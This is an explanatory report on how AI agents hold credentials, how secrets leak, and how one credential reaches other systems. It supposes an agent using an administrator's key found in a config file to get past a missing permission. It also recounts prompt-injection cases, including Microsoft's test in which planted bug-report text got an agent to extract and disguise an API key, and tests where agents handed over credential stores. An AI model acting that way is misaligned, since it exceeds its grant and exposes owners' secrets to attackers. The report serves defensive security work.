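# AI Agents' Stored Credentials: How Misuse Spreads Between Systems and How Access Logs Reveal It

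## How AI agents gain access to other systems

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. Most of these tools belong to other systems, such as a mailbox, a code repository, a customer database or a cloud account. These systems restrict access, so the agent's program has to hold credentials, which are secrets or tokens that a system accepts as proof that the caller may have access. Ordinary software holds credentials too, but an agent doesn't follow steps written in advance. Its model decides how to use the credentials as it runs, partly from text that other people wrote. Anyone who takes over the agent or copies one of its credentials gains the same access and can sometimes use it to get more. Any evidence of this is mostly in access logs, which contain one entry for each use of a credential or protected resource.

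A software company might use an agent to handle bug reports. When a customer writes that the monthly export fails, the agent reads the ticket in the help desk, looks up the customer's settings in the customer database, finds the fault in the code and opens a code change for an engineer to review. This takes four credentials, or three if the company runs the language model itself. For the help desk, the agent's program sends an API key, a fixed secret string that an administrator created. The customer database runs in the company's cloud, where the program has a cloud role and obtains short-lived tokens from the cloud platform. For the repository, the program sends an OAuth access token, which it has because an engineer connected the agent to her own account some weeks earlier. The fourth credential is an API key for the model provider.

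Each of these systems checks who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may do what it requests (authorization). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack sufficient authority from a human for a particular request. In the example, the repository host can confirm that the token is genuine and permits code changes, but it cannot confirm that the ticket called for this change.

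### The credentials an agent meets

The help desk's API key is the simplest kind of credential. The program sends it with every request, and it usually works until someone revokes it. Build pipelines, the automated systems that test and release software, often depend on similar tokens. The US non-profit MITRE covers the theft of these tokens in *Steal Application Access Token*, an entry in its catalogue of attack techniques.

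OAuth replaced the practice of users giving their passwords to other companies' applications. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with that practice. The application stored the password, typically in readable form, and had more access than it needed. The user could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also revoked access for every other application using it. With OAuth, a server instead issues the application an access token, which is usually short-lived and limited to a stated set of permissions, called scopes. The server may also issue a refresh token, which lasts longer and is used only to obtain new access tokens.

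Cloud roles and service accounts are machine identities, which are accounts that belong to software rather than to a person. The cloud platform supplies short-lived tokens to programs on a machine that has the role, so developers don't need to paste a secret into a file. Security then depends on protecting the machine. In MITRE's example from Microsoft's Azure cloud, an attacker who compromises a virtual machine with such an identity can request tokens just as the legitimate program does.

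Agents that work through a browser, clicking around the help desk as a support employee would, use session cookies. A website places a session cookie in the browser after a person logs in, and the browser returns it with each later request. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, South (2025) warns that such agents bypass the authorization controls that services have built into their programming interfaces. A cookie normally has no scope and gives access to whatever the logged-in person could open, which brings back much of the problem Hardt described in 2012.

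### One OAuth grant, step by step

The engineer's token for the repository came from an OAuth grant. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft that would replace the 2012 standard, defines four roles. Here the engineer is the resource owner, the agent's application is the client, the repository host is the resource server, and an authorization server issues the tokens.

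1. **Request.** The application sends the engineer's browser to the authorization server with the application's identifier and the scopes it wants. It also generates a random secret, keeps it, and sends along only a hash of it (a fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the secret).
2. **Consent.** The engineer logs in at the authorization server, with a second factor if her company requires one, and approves the request. The application never sees her password.
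3. **Authorization code.** The server sends her browser back to the application's registered address with a short-lived code. Hardt and colleagues recommend a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
4. **Tokens.** The application sends the code and the random secret directly to the authorization server, which recomputes the hash and compares. Someone who intercepted only the code would fail here. If everything matches, the server issues an access token and, at its discretion, a refresh token. A code yields tokens once. On a second attempt the server must refuse, and it should also revoke the tokens that it issued the first time.
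5. **Call.** The application sends the access token with its request to open a code change. The repository host checks that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the request.
6. **Refresh.** When the access token expires, the application sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. The engineer takes no part in this.

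The engineer approved an application and a list of scopes. She did not approve a specific task, such as the export fix, because the basic grant has no place to state one. If the scope permits writing to all her repositories, the agent can use the same token to fix the export, change the login code, or edit an old project she had forgotten about. With a refresh token, it can still be acting on that single approval weeks later. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that agents can continue operating long after the user's initial interaction, and recommends refresh tokens for this purpose.

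A grant can also include more scopes than the user remembers approving. Hardt and colleagues let the authorization server's policy determine whether a grant covers only the scopes the user has just approved or also those she approved earlier for the same application. The server may also grant less than the application requested, but it must then tell the application.

I think the main mismatch in this arrangement is between when OAuth applies policy and when an agent decides what to do.

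Hardt and colleagues consider it simpler for the authorization server to evaluate policy only when it creates a token, because the resource server then only has to validate the token. This suits an application whose code fixes its behaviour in advance, but an agent chooses its actions after the engineer has consented, using instructions and documents that did not exist at the time. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the authorization decision made at each tool call. This requires many more decisions, and if people have to make them, South expects users to face thousands of requests and approve them by reflex.

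Many agents reach their tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose access rules build on this same grant. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the agent's application is the OAuth client and the tool server is the resource server. Authorization is optional. A tool server that requires it refuses a first request without a token and, ideally, lists the scopes that the request needs. If the server lists none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, which is supposed to be minimal. When a later action needs more, the client requests the old and new scopes together, so permissions accumulate. These rules don't cover tool servers that run as local programs on the user's machine, which take their credentials from the environment on that machine.

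The protocol does set one firm limit on where a token can be used. The client must name the tool server the token is for, and a tool server must reject tokens meant for anyone else and must not pass them along. But a tool server often just connects the agent to another service. If the engineer's agent reaches the repository through a tool server, that server needs a further credential for the repository host. In late 2025, South found no full standard for this second connection, which often relied on custom code. The user may have consented carefully to the first connection and know nothing about the credential used for the second.

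### Why a stolen credential works

Most of these credentials are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, with no further proof of identity. Hardt and colleagues define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder. The repository host checks the string and its scope, but it does not check whether the string came from the agent's server or from a laptop on another continent, unless someone has added a control for that. API keys and session cookies generally work the same way.

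The engineer's second factor doesn't stop the thief, because she used it at step 2 and the thief starts at step 5. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* adds that changing the password may not help either, and that misuse through a programming interface is hard even for the service provider to detect, since it can look like a legitimate workflow. Misuse seems harder to detect on an agent's account than on a person's, because an agent may make hundreds of automated requests every night, which would look odd if a person's account suddenly did it.

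Refresh tokens are a partial exception. An application that has its own secret with the authorization server must also present that secret when it refreshes, so a thief cannot use the refresh token alone. Applications on a user's device usually cannot keep such a secret, so the draft requires other safeguards for them. Access tokens can also stop being bearer tokens if the server ties them to a cryptographic key that the caller must prove it holds. Hardt and colleagues recommend this but do not require it.

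### Acting for a user, or under its own identity

In the bug-report example, the agent opens the code change with the engineer's delegated access and reads the customer database under its own machine identity. OAuth provides the client credentials grant for software that acts on its own behalf. The application authenticates to the authorization server with its own secret or key and receives an access token. No user signs in or gives consent, and an administrator sets the permissions beforehand.

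Delegated access limits what an agent can do, since its token should carry fewer privileges than the user has, but it can make actions hard to attribute. South observes that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, so a log entry under an engineer's name may record her own work or the agent's. He wants services to require explicit delegation, in which the agent identifies itself separately from the user and shows whom it is acting for. If the agent has a machine identity instead, the log records its actions under its own name but may not show which person requested them.

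An agent using a machine identity is also not limited to the permissions of any particular user. If a support employee who isn't allowed to see payment details asks for them, and the agent's role covers the whole customer database, the database will accept the agent's query. The employee's permissions therefore have to be checked somewhere else before the query is sent. Many agents, including this one, switch between a user's permissions and their own within one task, which makes it harder to determine afterwards whose authority a given action used.

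### Lateral movement and the three ways of misuse

Lateral movement is the use of access to one system to gain access to another. MITRE describes attackers who pass through several systems and accounts before reaching their target, and notes that legitimate credentials may be stealthier than the attackers' own tools. In the simplest case, a thief with a stolen mailbox token requests password resets at other services and reads the replies. In the example, someone with the help desk's API key might search old tickets for a database password that a colleague pasted into a reply. An agent makes some of these steps unnecessary because it already has working connections to the help desk, the database and the repository.

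An agent's access can be misused in three ways: someone steals the credential, someone misleads the agent while it holds the credential, or the agent goes beyond its task.

A thief who copies an agent's key or token can use it without the agent. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) stress in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that a long-lived bearer token works outside the original agent, user and session. The thief does not have to break into anything to get one. MITRE includes cases in which a user is tricked into granting access to a malicious application through an OAuth grant that works as designed.

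An outsider can mislead an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, the customer's ticket could contain a line telling the agent to attach other customers' records to its reply. If the agent complies, it discloses those records even though no credential was stolen and every system received a valid request.

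This is a new form of an old problem called the confused deputy, in which someone gets a program to use its legitimate authority to do something they have no authority to do themselves. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the original case, at a company that rented out computer time. Users of a compiler there could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, which also held the billing file. When a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. Teaching slides from Aarhus University (2023) reject the obvious repairs. For instance, the compiler could refuse that file name, but other files in the directory may be just as sensitive, and guarding them is not a compiler's job. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own installation, and nothing in the request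 showed which one it was using.

Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection in the same way, as untrusted content exploiting the authority of the human who set the task. The agent's position is arguably worse than the compiler's, because the compiler received the file name in a slot meant for file names, while an agent receives the hostile instruction within the text it was supposed to read. The security guidance for the Model Context Protocol lists the confused deputy first among its attacks, in connection with tool servers that stand between an agent and another service.

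Keeping the secret away from the model protects against theft of the secret much more than against someone misleading the agent. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after moving credentials into a separate service that makes the authenticated calls. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12. They were rating their own company's product, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the gap makes sense because an agent that has never seen a secret can still carry out a permitted and destructive action. The two kinds of misuse can also occur together, as when injected text gets an agent to reveal a key that the attacker then uses directly.

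In the remaining case, an agent gains access without an outsider's involvement. In a request for information on agent security published on 8 January (Federal Register, 2026), NIST, the US standards institute, listed the risk that models take harmful actions even without adversarial input. One of its examples is specification gaming, where a system satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose the bug-report agent cannot run a test because its token lacks the permission. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, an application acting for a user should normally request a token with wider permissions, which gives the user a chance to refuse. The agent might instead find an administrator's key in a configuration file and use that to finish the task. The key is a bearer credential, so it works for anyone who holds it, including the agent.

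## Where agents' credentials are kept and how they are exposed

Keys end up in configuration files because programs, including the bug-report agent, have to start without a person there to type a password. The agent's help desk key might be in a file on the company's server, its model provider's key in an environment variable, and the engineer's refresh token in the database of the vendor that supplies the agent. Different people and programs can read each of these places. An agent can usually read them too, and therefore so can anyone who can influence what it does.

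### Configuration and environment files

Many projects keep their passwords and keys in a plain text file, often named .env, which the program loads when it starts. Anyone who can open the project folder can read the file, as can a coding agent working there and other programs running under the developer's account. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes malware that looked for an installed coding agent and had it search the computer for files likely to contain secrets.

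An agent can also expose secrets without any attacker. The model usually runs at an outside company, so whatever the agent reads goes to that company with the next request. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that NordLayer, a network security company, observed with its monitoring product. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes, and the project's instructions directed it to a GitLab access token in an environment file. The same file held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 separate sessions over three weeks and sent its contents to the outside AI service each time. When working in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables instead, which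 exposed more passwords. It acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials only after that.

The task needed only one token, but every credential in the file now needs replacing. The project's instructions pointed to the file, so each new session could repeat the mistake. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika notes that agents don't retain rules between sessions.

Agents also write secrets into files. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it runs a command. If the developer chooses not to be asked again, it saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, containing 2,539 secrets, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. Claude Code adds the file to the developer's personal list of files that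 Git, the version control program, should ignore. That list isn't copied with the project, so it doesn't protect copies on other machines. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude had co-authored the commit (the saved change) that altered the file. Scanners often miss these secrets because a password typed into a command can look like any other word.

Developers also leave keys in the instruction files they write for coding agents. Radware's *The New .env* reports hundreds of public projects with a live password or key in these files.

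### Environment variables

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Keeping a key there instead of in the project folder makes it harder to publish by accident. The program can still read the key at any time, and so can the programs it launches, unless someone removes the key first. Containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, don't solve this. In *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, a study for the identity company Okta, Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025) found a GitHub token in plain text in a container's metadata, where anyone able to inspect the container could read it.

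Build pipelines can receive many secrets as environment variables, including cloud credentials and tokens for publishing software. A Claude Code integration runs inside GitHub's pipelines and reads bug reports, proposed changes and comments, some of them from strangers. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic had protected the tool for running commands, which could run in a sandbox with the secrets removed, but had missed the tool for reading files. That tool ran in the main process, which still had the secrets, and could read them because Linux makes a process's environment variables available as a file.

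In Microsoft's lab test, planted text of the kind an outsider can put in a bug report got the agent to read the model provider's key and write it out in altered form. GitHub automatically redacts strings that match known key formats, but the altered key did not match. The key could then leave by any channel the workflow allowed, such as a public comment. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and on 5 May Anthropic blocked the file-reading tool from the sensitive files. Microsoft had begun the research after seeing real injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors, though it describes no theft of a key through this flaw.

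### Tool-connection settings

An application that uses the Model Context Protocol lists its tool servers in a settings file. For a server that runs on the user's own machine, the file often also contains the credential that the application passes to the server at startup. Winterford and colleagues examined the default settings files of Claude Desktop and two code editors, Cursor and VS Code, and found that any user of the computer could read them. Backup software copies these files unless an administrator excludes the folder, and common password-stealing malware already searches the places where they are stored. Some setups worked only with the credential in plain text, so developers could not replace it with a reference to a vault.

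GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025. The firm, which sells secret scanning, could confirm that 2,117 of them worked when it found them. It partly blames setup guides, because those for several popular tool servers show the key directly in the file.

A remote tool server with OAuth can avoid the problem, and Atlassian, which makes the documentation system Confluence, offers one. The settings file contains only a reference to the service, and the user logs in and gives consent as in the grant described earlier. A community-built server for the same products accepts passwords, personal tokens and OAuth, and uses the password if it finds more than one type of credential.

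Static keys can also come back after a company has moved to a managed connection. In a second case from NordLayer, the company's official connection appeared to block an assistant from Confluence pages that an employee wanted. The employee asked whether an API token would get around this, and it did. The company then had another credential to store, which its security team hadn't planned for.

### A vendor's token database

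When a company connects an agent hosted by a vendor, the vendor stores the credentials. The vendor's staff and systems may be able to read them, as may anyone who breaks in, and the customer usually cannot see any of this. Winterford and colleagues studied Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant for security teams, whose customers upload credentials for other security products to Microsoft's servers. Of the third-party plugins they analysed, 75% supported an API key, 20% a username and password, and only 5% an OAuth flow. Such a store therefore probably contains mostly long-lived secrets.

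A single mistake at a vendor can expose every customer. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery.ai, a registry that also hosts tool servers. The flaw exposed a token with far too many permissions, which allowed its holder to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. The researchers' public disclosure describes what the token made possible and is not evidence that a criminal used it.

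On 31 January 2026, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly discovered that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had left its whole authentication database unprotected. BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication* advised users to change their agents' keys "if that feature becomes available", which suggests that they couldn't at the time. In 2024, the AI hosting platform Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to its users' stored secrets and advised those affected to replace them. Kenney and colleagues caution that this access doesn't establish that every secret was copied or misused.

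Credentials stolen from a vendor can expose its customers' customers. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* describes how attackers used tokens stolen from the AI vendor Context.ai to get into the hosting company Vercel and reach its customers' environment variables.

### The model's context

A model's context is all the text it receives before it produces its next step, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of tool calls. A key enters the context when a user pastes it into the chat or a tool returns a file that contains it. The model provider then receives the key, and the model can repeat it in anything it writes. Kenney and colleagues list conversation history, execution logs, long-term memory, generated code and error messages as places where further copies accumulate.

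Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested how well agents keep credentials secret. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, with several models. In one test, the agent had to complete an inquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. It entered its entire credential store, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub token, in the email address field. Its instructions had mentioned a credential management tool, but nobody had asked it to reveal credentials.

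That test used a small model designed to work without the usual restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about the models most companies use. Kirk and Daly also work for Okta, which sells access management for agents. They report that agents on Anthropic's Claude models often recognised suspicious requests. But one OpenClaw agent supplied the refresh token for a test mailbox when asked, and only afterwards warned that the token should be revoked. Another, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, displayed a token in a terminal window, lost its memory of this in a restart, and later sent the chat a screenshot that included the token.

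In the screenshot test, the researchers played an attacker who had taken over the owner's account on Telegram, the messaging service the owner used to control the agent. Anyone who controls that account can ask the agent for anything it can read.

### A key taken through an agent's dashboard

Someone who could give instructions to agents run by a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, obtained one of METR's keys (METR, 2026). In March 2026 the researcher was running the agents on a personal cloud server, which held an API key for METR's account for publicly available models. The researcher had deliberately put the agents' dashboard on the internet behind a Google login. The application was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model had written it from plain-language requests, and a fault in it turned off the login check without warning.

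The dashboard stayed open to the public for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching newly registered websites for names related to AI agents. The attacker asked an agent for its key and set up a way to return to the server. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

METR offers several reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its evaluations use large volumes of model output and produce many spurious errors, so staff were used to both. Its usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests the developer had refused for exceeding a rate limit. The credits were free, so there was no budget to run out, and METR had no way at the time to set a spending limit on keys of this kind.

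Staff eventually recognised that the increase in usage didn't come from any evaluation, and traced it to the researcher's server. METR revoked all of the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the server and preserved a copy of the machine for investigation. Neither its own investigation nor its security consultant's found any compromise beyond the one key. METR keeps unreleased models and confidential data behind separate barriers, and the researcher had no access to them. That lack of access probably did more to limit the harm than the speed of the response. METR has since tightened its rules on putting credentials on machines it doesn't own, and now reviews applications before researchers make them public.

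Open access of this kind seems fairly common. In a separate study of misconfigured AI applications, Microsoft (2026) reports, based on data from its cloud security product, that 15% of remote MCP servers let callers reach sensitive internal data and functions without authentication.

### Conversation and tool logs

Agent software often records the conversation and each tool call with its result so developers can find faults. A secret that has passed through the context can remain in these records long after the session ends. Developers and platform administrators can typically read these records, as can anyone who obtains an administrator's password. In a security test of one agent platform, SRLabs logged in with exposed administrator credentials and could read every conversation between users and the assistant, as well as the files users had uploaded.

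The records can also leave the platform. Apiiro found secrets in chat transcripts, agent memory files and deployment notes that developers had committed to GitHub. Some keys reach logs without passing through a model. Winterford and colleagues point out that when a program sends an API key in a web address, the systems that log the address routinely store the key too.

Deleting a conversation that contains a credential is a poor remedy because the owner rarely knows how many copies exist. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorization headers, cookies and similar secrets before software writes the log, but keeping identifiers that show which connection the agent used.

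### Secret vaults

A secrets vault encrypts credentials and releases them to users or programs that have permission. Apple's Keychain does this on a Mac, and companies run central vaults for their servers. A vault prevents the exposures that come from leaving credentials in a plain text file on disk. It cannot control a secret after a program fetches it, and an agent that fetches a password may put it into its context like any other tool result.

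An agent's permission to fetch credentials can also last longer than the user intended. In another of Kirk and Daly's tests, the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for certain Keychain items, so an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could retrieve a Wi-Fi password and send it to the attacker over Telegram. A credential broker makes the authenticated call itself without giving the agent the secret.

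People also copy secrets out of vaults. In GitGuardian's data on companies' internal leaks, 28% of incidents occurred only outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, and 4% involved both code and these tools. The firm believes that many companies use vaults to keep secrets out of their code while staff paste the same secrets into messages. The bug-report agent could come across such secrets because its job includes reading old tickets.

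### How many secrets leak and how long they work

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. A hardcoded secret is a credential written directly into code or a settings file. The firm counts matches directly when a provider's keys have a distinctive format. Passwords and other strings without a fixed format cause more false alarms, so the firm filters them with machine learning and applies an extra check to the first occurrence. It leaves out repositories with abnormal leak rates, and it reprocessed its data back to 2021 with the same filters to make the years comparable.

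A large total is good for GitGuardian's business, and its claim that its filter is about 99% precise rests on internal evaluations. The total also includes secrets that may not work. GitGuardian could confirm only 8.8% of the secrets in the tool-connection files as working, but it can't test many kinds of secret, so some of the others may have worked too.

Coding agents contribute to the total, but it is hard to say how much. In 2025, 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The Claude Code commits were also about twice as long for much of the year, so each had more room for a leak. By December, their leak rate had fallen to about that of human developers.

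The figure for unrevoked secrets comes from a different test. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and over 64% still worked. One of the report's headings gives this as 64% of all secrets leaked in 2022, but the test covered only the confirmed ones. For 2025 secrets, GitGuardian's website gives 77%. If the two years are comparable, most owners who revoke a leaked secret do so early, and few of the others do so later.

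Luke Marshall, a researcher unconnected to GitGuardian, counted only secrets he could verify as live. NHI Management Group reports that he found 17,430 in about 5.6 million public GitLab repositories, or roughly one per 320. TechRadar's *Security researcher uncovers 17,000 secrets in public GitLab repositories* reports that he found more than 6,200 in 2.6 million repositories on Bitbucket, another code host. These rates are far below the 5.6% of public repositories in which GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret, as one would expect, since Marshall excluded dead keys. Some of the live secrets dated from 2009, which supports GitGuardian's findings on how long secrets stay live.

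ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025) reports that the cloud security firm Wiz examined 50 leading AI companies and found verified leaks of secrets at 65% of them. At one company, a token in a deleted copy of a repository still gave access to about a thousand private models.

GitGuardian says owners are slow to revoke keys because they are afraid of breaking something. The same key may be in a build system, several repositories and a container image, and replacing it means finding every copy. Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through software packages, collected secrets from 6,943 machines, and each live secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. GitGuardian's report gives the share of machines holding more than 10 secrets as about 30% in its text but 44% in its chart. More than half of the machines were build servers, where a key usually serves a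 whole team and nobody may remember who created it.

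## How one credential leads to other systems

The harm from a leaked credential depends on which systems it opens, and those systems often contain more credentials. Defenders can work out how far this goes by drawing a graph whose points are credentials and systems. Links run from each credential to the systems it opens, and from each system to the credentials that someone with that access could read there. A credential's reach, which security teams often call its blast radius, is every system that its holder can open, directly or through credentials found on the way. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorization in AI agents, describes research with a similar definition: all the resources that a user or program can access within a graph of permissions.

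### Calculating reach

1. List the credentials that the agent, or the thief, holds at the start.
2. List the systems that those credentials open.
3. Add every credential that the holder can read in those systems.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the larger set until a round adds nothing new.
5. Count the systems that the final set opens.

Let C₀ be the starting set of credentials and F(C) the credentials that someone holding the set C can read. Each round computes Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ F(Cₙ), and the procedure ends when Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ. It must end because a company has a finite number of credentials and no round removes any.

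In an invented example, an agent holds four tokens, one each for a mailbox, a code repository, a customer database and a team calendar. That number isn't unusual. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), one agent may hold credentials for customer records, email, cloud infrastructure and payments at once. The customer database also stores support tickets, and an employee has pasted a key to the company's cloud account into one of them. The cloud account holds a vault with 30 secrets, each of which opens one more system.

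| Round | New credentials | New systems | Systems so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 tokens | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Cloud key from the ticket | Cloud account and its vault | 6 |
| 2 | 30 secrets from the vault | 30 | 36 |
| 3 | None | None | 36 |

The agent can reach 36 systems, nine times as many as its list of tokens suggests. If someone removes the key from the ticket, the agent can reach only 4. If the key stays in the ticket but opens only one storage bucket that contains no secrets, the agent can reach 5. The agent holds the same four tokens in all three cases, so an inventory of its tokens would not reveal the difference.

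Moving half the secrets out of the vault would still leave a reach of 21, so it is better to fix the pasted key. Revoking the key breaks the link even if the agent can read other copies of it. The company could also limit the database token to the current customer's tickets, so that the agent would usually not see the key.

### What creates a link

The pasted cloud key is a secret left in data. People leave most of these secrets, but agents also add them during ordinary work. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted fake credentials in files, databases and web pages and gave agents routine jobs, such as moving a project or exporting an administrator's page. Nobody attacked the agents, and many of the jobs asked only for a report, summary or script that did not need the secret. On those jobs, the agents still copied a planted credential to a new place in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs,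 depending on which of five models they used.

GPT-5.4 copied credentials in 74.4% of the runs that moved content from a browser into local storage, but in only 2.6% of those that turned files into documentation. These two figures include some jobs that demanded a complete copy. On jobs that did not need the secret, detailed instructions on what to leave out cut GPT-5.4's rate from 13.9% to 0.3%, though they helped less with the two other models that Li and colleagues tested this way. The researchers wrote the jobs themselves, so the rates don't show how often this happens in companies. They counted only exact copies and therefore missed any secret that an agent had encoded or reworded. The results mean that an access graph can gain new links even when everyone is doing their job properly.

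Some links come from permission settings and need no secret. An administrator of a cloud platform can let one account assume another role, which gives it that role's access. Permission to change permissions has much the same effect, because an account that has it can grant itself new access. A scanner that looks for leaked keys will not find these links, so the graph has to include the platform's permission settings too.

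A shared account can give people access that their own permissions would not allow. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) describes a production database of code relationships that agents' tools reached through one shared session. The session did not enforce individual users' permissions, so anyone who had logged in through the tools could change the data. On cloud-hosted systems, other programs on the same machine might also inherit a saved token. Unused accounts can be just as useful to an intruder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a service account that a project team created to read a customer database and then forgot, leaving a permanent, unmonitored path to personal data.

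An agent that hands its own token to helper agents is sharing an account too. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) simulated 2,000 cases in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised helper with the shared token could take all 8,100 actions, compared with an average of 1.5 for one whose token covered only its task. The first number follows from the set-up, in which the shared token permits everything, and both researchers work for a company that sells this kind of control. Still, they seem right that each system a company adds increases the reach of a token that covers everything, but not the reach of a token for one task.

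When a user grants another application access to their account, this also creates a link from the vendor that stores the token to that account. In 2025, attackers stole tokens from Salesloft's Drift chat application and used them to get into its customers' Salesforce accounts. A company can usually list the applications its staff have approved but not who can read the tokens at the vendor, so its own graph will show only the last link of such a chain.

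### Crossing systems without stealing a credential

The procedure above gives an outsider with no credentials a reach of zero, which is misleading if the outsider can use prompt injection, as with the hostile ticket described earlier. In the invented example, an email with a hidden instruction could get the agent to look up customer records with its database token and send them in a reply. The instruction could also tell the agent to open a change in the code repository, in which case an action, rather than data, would pass from one system to another.

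*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes the version of this attack that steals data as a pattern of three systems: one where the outsider's instruction enters, one that holds the sensitive data and one that can send the data out. The agent connects systems that the outsider cannot reach directly. Securing each system separately may not stop the attack. The threat model in *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) assumes that every component is secure in isolation, but the attack still works because nothing properly separates untrusted text from the model's decisions about which tools to use.

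While the attacker has to act through the agent, the damage is limited to the systems the agent can access. In the example, those are the four systems that its tokens open, or all 36 if the injected text can also get the agent to find and use the cloud key. If the agent sends the attacker the key, the attacker no longer needs the agent and, as *MCP-DPT* (2026) notes, can move through systems the agent isn't connected to.

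Within that limit, counting systems doesn't show where data can go. Four systems have 12 one-way routes between them, since each can pass content to three others. Here, every route runs through the agent. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it on, and the other records where information came from and where it can flow. The mailbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to use it and strangers write much of its content. *MCP-38* (2026) points out that each operation in such a leak looks legitimate, so only the pattern of data flow reveals it.

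### From attack graphs to Heat-ray

Researchers drew graphs of this kind long before AI agents existed. In *Privilege Graph* (1994), Dacier and Deswarte drew each set of privileges as a point, and linked one point to another if someone with the first set could obtain the second. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler graphed the stages of an attack and gave each link an estimate of its time, cost or chance of success. An administrator could use the graph to look for the attacker's easiest paths, or to test whether a planned change would close them.

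These graphs quickly became too large to use. An earlier program took two hours on a network of only five machines and produced 5,948 points and 68,364 links. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002), could represent the same network with at most 229 points. They assumed monotonicity, meaning that an attacker who gains something never loses it. A program can then keep adding to one list of what the attacker has until nothing new appears, as in the reach calculation, instead of following every possible order of steps. The computation grows polynomially with the size of the network, while in the older methods it grew exponentially.

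*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) studied "identity snowball attacks" using the accounts of a real organization. When someone logs in to a work computer, the computer stores a ticket that lets it act for that person on other machines. An attacker who controls the computer can use the ticket on any machine where the person has administrator rights, collect the tickets stored there, and repeat the process. The attack doesn't require a fault in the login system, because the system has to let computers act for their users.

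Their graph had four kinds of link between machines, accounts and security groups. A machine led to the accounts that had logged in to it, an account led to its groups, and both accounts and groups led to the machines they administered. A path from one machine to another meant that an attacker on the first could take over the second. Over 8.5 days in March 2007, the researchers recorded 351,919 machines, accounts and groups, and about 4.5 million links. Of 1,000 sampled machines that people had logged in to, 981 could each lead to more than 1,000 others.

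Heat-ray looked for small sets of links whose removal would split the graph into separate parts, and it learned from an administrator's answers which removals would interfere with people's work. After ten rounds, only 41 of 1,000 sampled machines could lead to more than 1,000 others. Reviewing the 9,000 proposals and accepting 1,745 of them took under three hours. The early gains came from large groups, some with thousands of members, that had administrator rights they did not need, and from automated scripts that logged in everywhere with a powerful account. The researchers calculated the improvement on one organization's graph and did not measure it against real attacks.

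The comparison of Heat-ray with simpler rules is probably the most useful part for anyone protecting agents. One rule removed administrator rights from the groups with the most members and machines. It changed slightly more groups than Heat-ray did, but over 500 of the 1,000 machines could still each lead to more than 1,000 others. Another rule restricted powerful accounts to one machine each, and applying both rules still left over 240 such machines. Both rules were based on the immediate links of a group or account, but a link's importance depends on what can be reached through it. For the same reason, a search for the agent with the most tokens could easily miss the one that can read the pasted cloud key.

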